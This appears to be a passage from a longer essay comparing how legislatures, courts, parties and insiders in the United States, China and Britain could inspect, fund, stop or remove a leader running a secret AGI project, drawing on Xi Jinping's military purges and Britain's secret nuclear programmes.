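Goldsmith's examples show that outsiders can restrain a secret programme, but that it can take years. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants in October 2001. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005, and a court did not begin supervising the programme until January 2007. Some of the watchers have also gone since Goldsmith wrote, including the inspectors general Trump dismissed.

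Posner and Vermeule are probably closer to the truth about the first year of a secret AGI project, and Goldsmith is probably closer about a slower, more public one. But the political restraint Posner and Vermeule rely on would also be weak during that first year, because voters cannot punish a president for a project they have not heard of.

Congress could improve its position before any order is signed by making the next renewal of the Defense Production Act conditional on a joint committee, like the one of 1946, with the right to inspect any AI project that uses the Act. A president who needed the Act for ordinary military supplies would find that hard to veto. A bill now before Congress would instead extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The Act would then run to 2031, and Congress would give up the chance to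 bargain over renewal until well into the next president's term.

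## What constrains the leader under Communist Party control?

A Chinese leader pursuing an AGI project would not need a legislature to renew his powers. The Chinese Communist Party controls the government, the courts, the army and, when it chooses, private companies, so it could direct or shut down almost any laboratory in the country. The evidence that anyone could stop the Party's own leader is much weaker. People discussing Chinese AI often mistake the Party's control over companies for a limit on Xi Jinping.

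### The Party above the state

The Party has about 100 million members. Every five years, a congress of some 2,300 delegates elects a Central Committee, which had 205 full members and 171 alternates in 2022. The Central Committee then elects a 24-member Politburo, a Standing Committee of seven Politburo members, and the general secretary. Xi has held that post since 2012. In practice, the senior leaders agree on the names beforehand. The Central Committee usually meets only once a year, for a few days.

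The state has its own cabinet (the State Council), courts and legislature, but Party committees work inside all of them and the Party chooses their senior staff. Under the constitution, the nearly 3,000 deputies of the legislature, the National People's Congress, approve the budget, and they elect and can remove the president and the chairman of the state's military commission. In practice, the full Congress has apparently never voted down a bill or budget that the leadership put before it. It came closest in 1992, when about a third of the deputies voted against the Three Gorges Dam or abstained, but the government still built the dam. Party committees also supervise the judges. In 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhou Qiang, told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

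On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress amended China's constitution by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018) explains the changes. Article 1 now describes the Party's leadership as the defining feature of socialism with Chinese characteristics. Previously, only the preamble had mentioned the Party, and Chinese scholars disagree about whether the preamble has legal force. If it has none, the amendment made competitive multi-party politics unconstitutional for the first time. The Congress also removed Article 79's limit of two consecutive five-year terms for the president.

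The presidency is largely ceremonial, and the general secretary has never had a term limit. But since the 1990s one man had usually held the top posts in the Party, the state and the army, so the presidential term limit set a date by which people could expect a handover of all three. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) called the removal of that limit a reversal of the collective leadership and orderly succession that Deng Xiaoping had promoted after Mao Zedong's death. Lu Xi, quoted in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Strongman tactics* (2018), thought the removal reflected the Party's wishes as well as Xi Jinping's. That may be true, but the vote of 2,958 to two is poor evidence for it.

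The same amendment set up a State Supervision Commission to investigate officials. It limited the commission's head to two consecutive terms (ten years), although the president has no term limit.

### Starting and paying for an AGI project

A Chinese AGI project would most likely fall under the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body created in 2023. The commission absorbed several older groups, which the Asia Society thinks significantly weakened the State Council's role in science policy compared with the Party's. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Standing Committee, chairs it.

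The Central Science and Technology Commission already approves large national projects. Using local news and ministry documents, Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, found that it had approved a national programme for deep underground exploration and mining, and had reviewed the rules for distributing central science funding to the provinces. It could approve an AGI programme the same way, without a vote in the legislature. Goodrich found almost no public mention linking the commission to AI, although he was nearly certain that it was working on AI in private. He could not tell whether it also oversees military research.

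Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, took the disclosure of Ding's role as a sign that Xi was delegating more. But Ding used to run Xi's office, and Xi can take the role back from a former aide.

Several ministries would also want a part in the project. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, mapped them in 2026:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy and builds much of the country's computing infrastructure. The leadership apparently gave it the coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared, but never announced this.
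- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the top leaders, funds national projects and houses the office of Ding's commission.
- The Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with industrial uses and technical standards.

Sheehan thinks the Party holds the real political power, through direct reporting lines or the Party committees inside these bodies. He also warns that some links on his charts show control that exists only on paper, and others show control that is real but informal.

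The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, sets a common direction. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in technologies such as advanced chips, and for the use of AI across the economy. These are goals for a whole industry and do not order a single AGI project, but officials can cite them to justify spending heavily on one.

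The leader could easily find money for an AGI project. In March 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission announced a guidance fund of 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion), The Wire China reported. Such funds combine government money with private investment, so the annual budget vote covers only part of what they spend.

A military project would need even fewer approvals. Holly Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* cites a Chinese scholar's account of the internal rules of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Under those rules, the commission's chairman, Xi, must personally approve military budgets and the development of major weapons. If he classed AGI as a weapon, he could start the project and approve its funding himself.

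### Inspecting and stopping it

Chinese regulators have more practice than most at examining AI models. The Cyberspace Administration makes companies register many of their models and test them before release. Sheehan writes that it focused for years on whether a model might produce forbidden political content, but in 2025 two bodies under it published a framework that also covers extreme risks such as loss of human control. These rules mainly concern services offered to the public. The 2023 regulation on generative AI exempts systems that an organisation develops and uses without offering them to the public in China, and a secret state project would fit that exemption.

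The Party's hold on the companies does not depend on these rules. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three members, and company law requires firms to support it. A state-backed fund has owned 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021, with a seat on its board. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. The Party plans to extend its hold. HK01's *五中全會：增選中央軍委副主席張升民為中央政治局委員* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the Central Committee's October meeting, includes an instruction to concentrate on building up Party organisations in "emerging fields", and AI companies are an obvious target.

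An engineer who resigned from a Chinese AGI project in protest could have trouble leaving the country. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The following month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports.

The Party could therefore inspect a Chinese AGI project and could probably stop it, which is why Victor Shih expects the Party to act quickly against an AI that threatened its rule. But the inspectors report to the Party's leaders. The Cyberspace Administration is the office of a Party commission that Xi used to chair and that his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs now, so an inspector who discovered that Xi was misusing the project would have to tell Cai.

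### An army that answers to one man

The Central Military Commission is formally two bodies, one of the Party and one of the state, with essentially the same members. The state constitution has made its chairman responsible for the whole commission since 1982, but for a long time the chairman was not always the Party leader. Jiang Zemin kept the military post for two years after handing the Party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002. Snape calculates that different men led the Party and the army for over a third of the period between 1981 and 2012. When the posts were split, the general secretary had to take into account someone else who could speak to the generals for the Party.

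Xi closed that gap with what the Party calls the chairman responsibility system. Snape traces it through dozens of documents issued over 13 years. Xi must sign all official papers issued in the commission's name. He approves its meetings and their agendas, and even its vice-chairmen need his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops. In 2017 the Party wrote the system into its own constitution. *Military pledges total loyalty to Xi* (Zhang, 2017), a report in the state-run China Daily, described a commission document that promised resolute obedience to Xi's orders.

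Five of the commission's seven members have since fallen, as The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) sets out:

| Member chosen in 2022 | Main role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expulsion that autumn |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expulsion in October 2025 |
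| Li Shangfu | Defence minister in 2023 | Expulsion in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Under investigation from January 2026, expulsion that autumn |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Expulsion in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline | Vice-chairman since October 2025 |

The Central Committee promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo on 29 October 2026. He made his career in political work and discipline, so the commission now has no professional battlefield commander. Mint's *China expels 2 top generals ‘disloyal’ to CCP* notes that Zhang Youxia and Liu had been its only members with combat experience.

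The order of events in their case shows how little the formal bodies decided. The two men's careers ended when the investigation became public on 24 January. The standing committee of the National People's Congress removed them from their state posts in late August, the Politburo expelled them from the Party on 21 September, and the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion on 29 October.

Official statements blame corruption for the generals' removal. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) accuses them of taking huge bribes, forming cliques and being disloyal to the Party. Wilson (2026), in *China's Communist Party Turns the Blade on Itself*, defends that account from a socialist point of view. He points out that Xi was removing men who had risen under him, including an old ally, and argues that a leader eliminating rivals would have no need to do this. This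 is a reasonable objection to the simplest story of a power struggle, but a leader can also come to fear his own appointees, and bribery charges are convenient in an army where bribes for promotion are common.

Analysts disagree on whether Xi's purge of top military commanders shows strength. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) says the purge has tightened his control but raised doubts about the army's readiness to fight. A Japanese analysis republished by HeadTopics, *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, describes Xi as a leader in difficulty. Mao and Deng also purged powerful generals but quickly replaced them, whereas Xi has left key posts empty. The article says he had not inspected a single unit in 2026. Those he expelled include two former heads of the Central Military Commission's general office, one of whom had worked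 for him since the 2000s.

One contributor to ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping's New Military Position* wrote that it has never been clear from outside how closely the Party controls the army. In January 2011 the air force first flew its new stealth fighter while the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, was visiting. Gates thought afterwards that Hu Jintao, then chairman of the Central Military Commission, had not known about the flight. If he was right, foreigners should be cautious about inferring control from an organisation chart. Even on the most optimistic reading of the purge, the generals would be only a weak check on an AGI project, because they could frustrate Xi by incompetence or delay but not overrule him.

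### The case that Chinese leaders do have limits

The Party had good reasons to restrain its leaders after Mao. In a speech in August 1980, Deng argued that too much power in one person's hands had made Mao's disasters possible. The 1982 constitution introduced the limit on presidential terms, and older leaders gradually began to retire. Members of the Standing Committee came to run separate policy areas and settle large questions by consensus. Power passed from Jiang to Hu, and then from Hu to Xi, without violence.

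The Party has also removed leaders. Its elders forced out Hu Yaobang as general secretary in January 1987 because they thought he had been soft on student protests. His successor, Zhao Ziyang, lost the post after opposing martial law in 1989 and spent most of the rest of his life under house arrest. Both cases show that a general secretary can fall without a coup. But Deng Xiaoping, who chaired the Central Military Commission, held the real power and removed both men, so neither case shows that the Party can remove its strongest leader.

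Hua Guofeng is a better precedent. Hua, Mao's chosen successor, was Party chairman, premier and chairman of the Military Commission at the same time, but by mid-1981 Deng and his allies had forced him out of all three posts, mostly through Party meetings. However, Hua had led for only a few years, and his opponents were revolutionary veterans who had commanded armies and had friends throughout the Party. No comparable group of elders is visible today.

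Below the top, Chinese politics involves plenty of bargaining. *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's study of energy projects, found that ministries and provinces of equal rank could not give one another orders, so a large project moved only when enough of them agreed. Scholars call this "fragmented authoritarianism", and AI policy still has some of it. Sheehan describes officials competing in 2024 over which agency would own a Chinese AI safety institute. They ended up with a loose association of existing bodies. In 2023, a new data agency took some of the Cyberspace Administration's powers, but its first director came from that administration, perhaps as a compromise.

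Different agencies and provinces control the chips, electricity, land and data that an AGI project would need, so they could slow it down considerably. This kind of resistance works best when nobody senior is paying attention, but Xi would be paying attention to AGI. The Party's central commissions also exist largely to overcome such resistance.

The Party has its own account of how it restrains power. Officials call the system "whole-process people's democracy", in which citizens take part through consultation, local elections and supervision of officials rather than by choosing between parties. The government says people submitted more than three million online comments on the 15th Five-Year Plan. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the official statement from October's meeting, lists the people's oversight of the government and the Party's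 own "self-reform" as the Party's two ways to avoid the decline that ended every Chinese dynasty.

Consultation can improve a plan, but it cannot block one the leadership wants, and people cannot comment on a project they have never heard of. Self-reform is a stronger check. The Party's discipline inspectors punished 889,000 people in 2024 and have brought down Politburo members. But they work under the Central Committee's leadership, so to investigate Xi they would need the approval of his colleagues, and probably of Xi himself.

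The October meeting also adopted a long resolution on Party discipline, in language that surprised some readers. According to the HeadTopics article, the resolution stresses inner-party democracy and collective leadership, terms that had fallen out of favour under Xi, and forbids individuals to place themselves above the organisation. The article mentions the possibility that Xi conceded this wording in return for support for what would amount to life tenure. Hürriyet Daily News' *China adopts measures to tighten discipline in Communist Party* (2026) adds that the official summary did not call him the "People's Leader", despite speculation that it would.

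Despite these signs, the resolution is probably aimed at lower officials. One sentence of the meeting's summary calls for both tighter rules on how the heads of Party bodies use their power and stronger central control. A senior official said in Xinhua's *Xi plays decisive role in drafting CPC leadership's resolution* (2026) that Xi led the drafting group himself. A limit that the leader writes, interprets and enforces won't constrain him for long if he wants to break it.

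The end of China's strict pandemic lockdowns is a more convincing example. Xi was closely identified with them, but the government abandoned most of them in December 2022, days after protests in several cities. The protests were probably only one cause, since the virus was already escaping control and the economy was suffering. Still, even Xi could not indefinitely sustain a policy that confined hundreds of millions of people to their homes. An AGI laboratory would not burden the public in this way, and its failures would be much easier to hide.

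### The return to personal rule

The political scientist Susan Shirk argued in a 2018 article, *China in Xi's "New Era"*, that Xi had undone much of Deng's system and returned China to personal rule. She partly attributes this to how badly collective leadership had worked under Hu Jintao, when Standing Committee members protected their own areas, corruption spread, and many in the Party wanted a stronger leader. Once Xi had begun to purge officials, others had strong reason to show loyalty. She worries that a leader surrounded by frightened people hears little bad news and makes larger mistakes.

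Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) traces the problem to Mao. In his last decade Mao replaced many powerful veterans with people who could not threaten him, such as inexperienced radicals and officers with an embarrassing past in a defeated faction of the revolutionary army. The veterans who returned after his death also preferred younger leaders without large networks. By the time Xi took over, Shih argues, few people at the top had the connections to resist him. On this view, the collective leadership of the 1990s and 2000s depended less on its rules than on the veterans who backed them, and it grew weaker as they died.

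Shirk served in the State Department under President Clinton, and she and Shih work at the same research centre in San Diego, so their views are not fully independent. But events have supported their argument. Xi took a third term as general secretary in 2022 with a Standing Committee made up of allies, and NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that observers widely expect him to take a fourth in 2027.

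The Central Committee has meanwhile become emptier. According to the communique, 162 full members and 117 alternates attended in October, 279 of the 376 chosen in 2022. NPR quotes the analyst Neil Thomas as calling this attendance rate, 74 per cent, the lowest since Mao's time. Wilson says that only two of the 44 serving officers elected to the committee in 2022 still have their seats. The October meeting confirmed 33 expulsions, so the remaining members know what can happen to colleagues who lose Xi's trust.

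### How a leader like Xi could lose power

Under the Party's constitution, the Central Committee elects the general secretary, and presumably it could vote him out. But the general secretary calls the meetings of the Politburo, which in turn calls the meetings of the Central Committee, so his opponents would have to get a meeting held before he could have them arrested.

Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in October 1964. Leonid Brezhnev and his allies called him back from holiday, confronted him in the Party's top committee and had the Central Committee accept his resignation, all within two days. No soldiers fought, but the plotters had first won over the head of the KGB, which controlled Khrushchev's bodyguards, so the vote formalized a result they had already secured.

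Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) shows that Khrushchev's fate was fairly typical. Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War:

| How they lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders, such as ministers or soldiers | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
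| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count leaves out leaders who died in office of natural causes or left according to the rules, so it can't be used to estimate how likely Xi is to fall. It does show where the danger to a dictator usually comes from. If a Chinese leader used an AGI project to make his power permanent, the main check on him would be a coup or palace revolt by the handful of colleagues, generals and bodyguards best placed to stop him.

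China's record suggests that this check is weak while a leader is fully in command. Mao's heir apparent, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in September 1971 while fleeing the country, after what the Party described as a failed plot to kill Mao. In October 1976 senior leaders used the palace guard to arrest Mao's widow and her three closest allies, but they waited until four weeks after Mao's death. Many of the dictators in Svolik's table led countries that, unlike China, had weak parties and frequent military coups.

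Svolik's theory helps to explain why. A dictator's allies can restrain him only if they can credibly threaten to overthrow him, and rules such as term limits last only while that threat is credible. Each time he takes more power and survives, the threat becomes less believable. Eventually his allies have no way to punish him, and he tends to stay in power until he dies. The easy repeal of the presidential term limit suggests that Xi was already close to that point in 2018, and the gutting of the Military Commission suggests that he may have reached it. The purges could also strengthen the threat, because generals who expect to be arrested next have less to lose. Nobody outside a very small circle can know whether any of them are plotting, since a plot that outsiders could detect would probably have failed already.

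The leader's allies also need to notice when he is gaining power, and Svolik thinks regular meetings of Party bodies help by making his moves easier to see. Xi could keep an AGI project out of such meetings by running it through the Military Commission, where he approves the weapons, the money and the agenda. His colleagues might then learn what the AGI could do only after it had enabled him to rule without them.

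Even if insiders overthrew the leader, outsiders would have little reason to feel safer. The new leaders would have taken power by conspiracy and force, would owe nothing to voters or courts, and would control the AGI project.

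## Does parliamentary sovereignty restrain a British government?

British politicians can remove their leader openly through ordinary politics. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, is the seventh prime minister in a decade, and four of the previous six lost office because their own MPs stopped supporting them. But a prime minister who keeps their MPs' support faces fewer legal limits than an American president does.

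### Unlimited power, usually in the government's hands

Parliamentary sovereignty is the rule that Parliament may make or repeal any law, and that no court may strike down its statutes. The Oxford law professor A. V. Dicey gave the rule its standard form in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885). The legal scholar Martin Loughlin writes in *A.V. Dicey and the Making of Common Law Constitutionalism* that Dicey's framework still prevails, "for good or ill".

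Parliament has unlimited legal power, but it usually follows the government it is supposed to check, because ministers sit in Parliament and normally command a majority in its elected chamber, the House of Commons. In 2024 Labour won 411 of the 650 seats with about a third of the vote. Up to 95 MPs can be ministers, and all of them must vote with the government or resign. Parliamentary sovereignty has a reputation as a safeguard because Parliament won its power from kings. It defeated Charles I in a civil war and replaced James II, and later monarchs had to govern through laws it had passed.

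Dicey noticed the problem himself, writing in an introduction he added in 1914 that a cabinet with a steady majority "finds little check upon its powers". Lord Hailsham, a former Conservative minister, called the system an "elective dictatorship" in 1976, when Labour was in office. He returned to government three years later and left the system largely unchanged.

Dicey's rule also means that no Parliament can bind a later one, or even itself. In 2011 Parliament made most early elections conditional on the agreement of two-thirds of all MPs. Boris Johnson failed three times to get two-thirds in 2019, so he had Parliament set an election date through a short act, which needed only a simple majority. Parliament could override a law creating a powerful AGI inspectorate just as easily.

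Even the maximum length of a Parliament depends on an ordinary statute. In 1716, MPs elected for three years voted to stay for seven, which Dicey thought the most significant example of Parliament's sovereignty. During the Second World War, Parliament postponed the general election a year at a time, and the Commons elected in 1935 sat for almost ten years. The unelected House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year, but it can veto any extension of Parliament beyond five years. That veto would be the main legal obstacle to a government that wanted to cancel an election while it finished an AGI project, but it is not very secure, because a prime minister can appoint as many new lords as he likes.

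### Starting the project

A British AGI project could begin without a vote in Parliament. Ministers can act without a statute under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch personally. These powers cover war, the deployment of troops and treaties, as BFPG's *Government Foreign Policy Must Reckon with an Increasingly Muscular Parliament* explains. The defence secretary could hire researchers and buy chips as part of running the armed forces.

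Ministers would find it harder to take over a private laboratory. In 1920 the country's highest court ruled that the government had to pay for a London hotel it had occupied during the First World War. Parliament had already passed a law on taking property for defence, so ministers could not use the prerogative to avoid its terms.

Parliament can give ministers a new power quickly, though. On Saturday 12 April 2025 it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day. Ministers feared that the Chinese owner of British Steel would let the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go cold, and the act let them give the company orders and enter its premises, by force if necessary. Truman's seizure of American steel mills failed in court because he had acted without Congress. A British government with a majority could get a similar act for an AI laboratory through Parliament in a weekend, but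 it would still have little control over an American parent company.

Parliament can also change the law after the government has lost in court. In 1964 the Burmah Oil company won a ruling that it was entitled to compensation for installations that British troops had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. The following year Parliament cancelled that right retrospectively.

A prime minister could also use the prerogative to enter a joint project. Since 2010 governments have normally had to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The Commons can vote repeatedly to delay ratification, but it cannot reject the treaty outright, and it has never used the power to delay. The rule does not cover informal memorandums of understanding.

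The wartime Quebec Agreement on the atomic bomb, which Aschenbrenner uses as a model for a coalition, shows why an ally should be wary of relying on a veto. Churchill told MPs in 1954 that the subject had been too secret to reveal to Parliament, so the question of ratification never arose (Hansard, 1954). Clement Attlee's government had already accepted a replacement agreement without the veto in January 1948, and MPs could not object because they did not know Britain had the veto.

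### Paying for it in secret

The same government built a British atomic bomb. In October 1946 its finance minister, Hugh Dalton, and its trade minister, Stafford Cripps, argued in a ministerial committee that Britain could not afford a uranium plant costing £30–40 million. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, insisted that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it" and got his way, according to the British Academy's *Chronology* of nuclear decisions.

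Attlee then set up a new committee, GEN 163. At its only meeting, on 8 January 1947, he and five other ministers authorised work on atomic weapons without giving the full cabinet a say. Dalton and Cripps were absent, which the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022) says was no coincidence.

MPs asked about the programme and learned very little. In May 1947 one asked how many people were working on atomic research and what it had cost, and a minister replied that an answer would not be in the public interest (Hansard, 1947). In April 1948 another asked how spending on the bomb compared with spending on peaceful uses, and the minister responsible said he could not separate the two (Hansard, 1948). On 12 May 1948, 16 months after the decision, the defence minister finally told the Commons that Britain was developing atomic weapons, but he refused to add any details. In December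 1949 a minister still maintained that governments always withheld development work on defence projects from the public (Hansard, 1949).

The programme continued after the October 1951 election returned Churchill to power. He discovered that Labour had spent about £100 million on it without telling Parliament. Two days after a briefing on how Labour had hidden the cost, he approved the first test.

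The cabinet was a little more assertive over the hydrogen bomb in July 1954. Some ministers complained that Churchill had not consulted them, and the meeting broke up in disarray, but the cabinet approved the weapon 19 days later.

Chevaline, an upgrade to Britain's Polaris nuclear missiles, stayed secret for longer. It was meant to get their warheads past the defences around Moscow. Edward Heath and three of his ministers approved its development in October 1973. Labour took office in March 1974, and its manifesto for the October election renounced any new generation of nuclear weapons. A month after the election, Harold Wilson told his cabinet that the upgrade was relatively cheap. Officials had estimated that it would cost about £170 million over ten years. By 1977 the estimate was £810 million, partly because of inflation, but James Callaghan and a small group of ministers decided to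 continue.

MPs learned about Chevaline in January 1980, when Margaret Thatcher's defence secretary announced that it would cost about £1 billion. Heath, Wilson and Callaghan had all kept the project from them. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, complained in 1982, and the Ministry of Defence began sending Parliament regular reports on its largest projects.

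Those reports would make a repeat harder, and an AGI project would need data centres too big to hide completely. But a government could describe the data centres as ordinary military computing. MPs approve public spending in very large blocks, and they last rejected a government request in 1919, when they refused to pay for a bathroom for the Lord Chancellor.

### What MPs can inspect

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) can see more secret material than any other committee in Parliament. It has nine members from the two Houses and oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications. The prime minister nominates candidates for membership and can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports, and ministers can refuse to give it particular information. It does not normally examine ongoing operations.

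The remit of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee would cover an AGI project inside GCHQ, but not most projects run by the Ministry of Defence. The AI Security Institute has the technical staff to examine advanced models, but it is part of a government department, so its inspectors would report to a minister.

The prime minister's control over publication can keep a report from voters until after an election. The committee finished a report on Russian interference in British politics before the general election of December 2019, but it did not come out until the following July. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, a successor committee had to publish it.

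In 2026 the Intelligence and Security Committee got an unusual chance to decide what the public could see. On 4 February the Commons demanded papers about Peter Mandelson, whom Keir Starmer had appointed ambassador to Washington and later dismissed. The government agreed that the committee, not ministers, would decide which passages to withhold on grounds of national security or international relations. But ministers would still choose which papers the demand covered, the committee reported after meeting officials on 10 February. Sixteen days later, it said it had received no documents. It considered its first one on 5 March and approved the redaction the government wanted (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026).

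Westminster Brief's *Lord Mandelson* records that a member later told the Commons the government also planned to redact papers for reasons the House had not allowed. In a Lords debate also covered by Westminster Brief, another member said the committee had not seen Mandelson's full vetting files, though he accepted that there were good reasons for withholding them. Still, this was a dispute about one man's appointment, with the press watching and the Commons formally demanding the papers. A committee investigating a secret AGI project would have neither advantage and might not know which documents to ask for.

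### Can MPs stop the government?

Parliament's best-known success against the prerogative came on 29 August 2013, when MPs rejected David Cameron's plan for military action in Syria by 285 votes to 272. Cameron dropped the plan, although the law did not require him to. No prime minister had lost a vote on military action since 1782 (Strong 2023, *Does Parliament decide on war?*). Strong, like many others, thought at the time that a new convention had emerged, under which governments would seek MPs' consent before using force.

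Later prime ministers often used force without asking MPs to vote. Cameron himself authorised two drone strikes in Syria in 2015 without a vote, citing the need for speed and secrecy. Theresa May joined an attack on Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018 while MPs were on holiday, and MPs got no vote afterwards either, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*. O'Grady's *Does the government need parliament's approval to take military action?* describes how Rishi Sunak called a cabinet meeting and briefed the opposition leader and the Speaker of the Commons before British forces struck the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024, but he did not ask MPs to vote.

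On 1 March 2026 Starmer announced in a video that American forces could use British bases to attack Iranian missile sites. John Fitsiou started a petition, *Hold an immediate parliamentary vote on US use of UK bases*. Starmer told the Commons the next day that the decision was lawful as collective self-defence (Julian Lewis, 2026, *Prime Minister*). Three weeks later another MP was still asking for a vote (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A backbencher's bill, the *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill* (UK Parliament), would have required a parliamentary vote on deployments and on foreign use of British bases, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

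According to the Constitution Unit at University College London, the government can choose whether and when to consult MPs on military deployments. Strong found that most observers already accepted exceptions for emergencies and secret operations. A prime minister could easily claim that an AGI project was both.

MPs are much stronger when the government has no majority. In September 2019, 21 Conservatives joined the opposition and within a week passed a law that forced Johnson to seek a delay to Brexit. A minority government might face a similar law halting an AGI project. Burnham inherited a large majority, so dozens of Labour MPs would have to rebel for such a law to pass.

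### What the courts can do

Judges can still stop ministers from exceeding their powers. The businesswoman Gina Miller brought two cases that show how valuable this is.

In January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled by eight to three that ministers could not use the treaty prerogative to begin Britain's departure from the EU. Leaving would change domestic law and remove people's rights, so ministers needed an act of Parliament. Parliament passed one in less than two months, giving the government the power it wanted.

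The second case protected Parliament itself. In late August 2019 Johnson advised the Queen to suspend it for five weeks shortly before the Brexit deadline. On 24 September all 11 judges held that this was unlawful because he had given no good reason for keeping Parliament from its work. MPs returned the next day. The case took less than four weeks, so a British court can rule as quickly as an AGI project might require, at least when the government acts in public.

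The Human Rights Act 1998 lets judges declare that a statute is incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The statute stays in force, and Parliament decides whether to change it. In December 2004 the country's highest court made such a declaration about a law that allowed foreign terrorism suspects to be imprisoned without trial. Most of the prisoners remained in custody until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the law with one that allowed curfews and other restrictions instead. Governments have usually changed the law after a declaration, but they don't have to.

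Parliament went further in the Safety of Rwanda Act 2024, which required judges to treat Rwanda as safe and barred them from considering evidence that it might send people on to unsafe countries. The government wanted to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, but in November 2023 the Supreme Court had unanimously found, on the evidence, that Rwanda might return refugees to countries where they faced persecution. Before the act passed, the government signed a new treaty with Rwanda and argued that the treaty had removed this danger.

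Another Parliament could require judges to accept that an AGI system is safe, or that ministers have it under control, whatever the engineers say in evidence. Judges might resist in an extreme case. In 2005, in a case about the fox hunting ban, several of the country's most senior judges suggested that parliamentary sovereignty might have limits, for instance if Parliament tried to abolish the courts' power to review the government. No British court has yet refused to apply an act on that ground. The Rwanda scheme ended because Labour won the July 2024 election and cancelled it.

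### Removing a prime minister

The strongest British check is political. A simple majority in the Commons can bring down a government through a vote of no confidence, as happened to Callaghan's by one vote in 1979. In recent years the governing party's own MPs have usually acted first.

| Prime minister | Start of the final crisis | Days until he or she announced a resignation | Further days in office |
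|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson | First cabinet resignations, 5 July 2022 | 2 | 61 |
| Liz Truss | Tax-cutting budget, 23 September 2022 | 27 | 5 |
| Keir Starmer | Burnham's election to Parliament, 19 June 2026 | 3 | 28 |

Johnson survived a vote of his own MPs, 211 to 148, a month before his ministers deserted him. Starmer won a landslide in 2024, but Labour lost seats in the local elections of May 2026 and more of his MPs called for him to go. When Burnham won his seat, Starmer promised to fight him (WTOP News, *Starmer vows to fight as Burnham’s election win fuels a Labour leadership*, 2026), but by 22 June he had given up. A British prime minister is much easier to remove than an American president, whose conviction takes 67 senators, or Xi, whose removal would take a secret plot.

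A departing prime minister keeps full powers until a successor takes over, which took two months in Boris Johnson's case. A prime minister facing removal could also try to avoid it by asking the King to dissolve Parliament for an early election. The King might refuse, but under the Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022 no court may question the use of the power to dissolve Parliament.

This check's main weakness is that MPs usually act over things they and their voters can see. Johnson lost office after scandals and Truss after a financial panic. A successful secret project would cause neither. Even if some MPs found out, they would have to persuade enough colleagues to act without revealing official secrets. A formal challenge to a Labour leader also needs nominations from a fifth of the party's MPs, about 80 people.

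A new prime minister would normally come from the same party and take over its majority and the AGI project. WXXI News' *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026) reports that the next general election is not expected for another three years. Burnham seems secure for now, but in *PM speech at the Lord Mayor's Banquet* (2026), delivered on 16 November, he joked that after another decade like the last, the Cenotaph, the national war memorial, would run out of space for former prime ministers.

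### Do parliamentary democracies last longer?

The political scientist Juan Linz thought this ease of removal was a major advantage. In *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), he argued that a president and a legislature can both claim to speak for the people, with no democratic way to settle which should prevail. A failing president also stays for a fixed term, so opponents may turn to the army. A parliamentary system can replace its leader without a constitutional crisis. Linz observed that the United States was the only presidential democracy with a long history of constitutional continuity, though Chile had come close before its 1973 coup.

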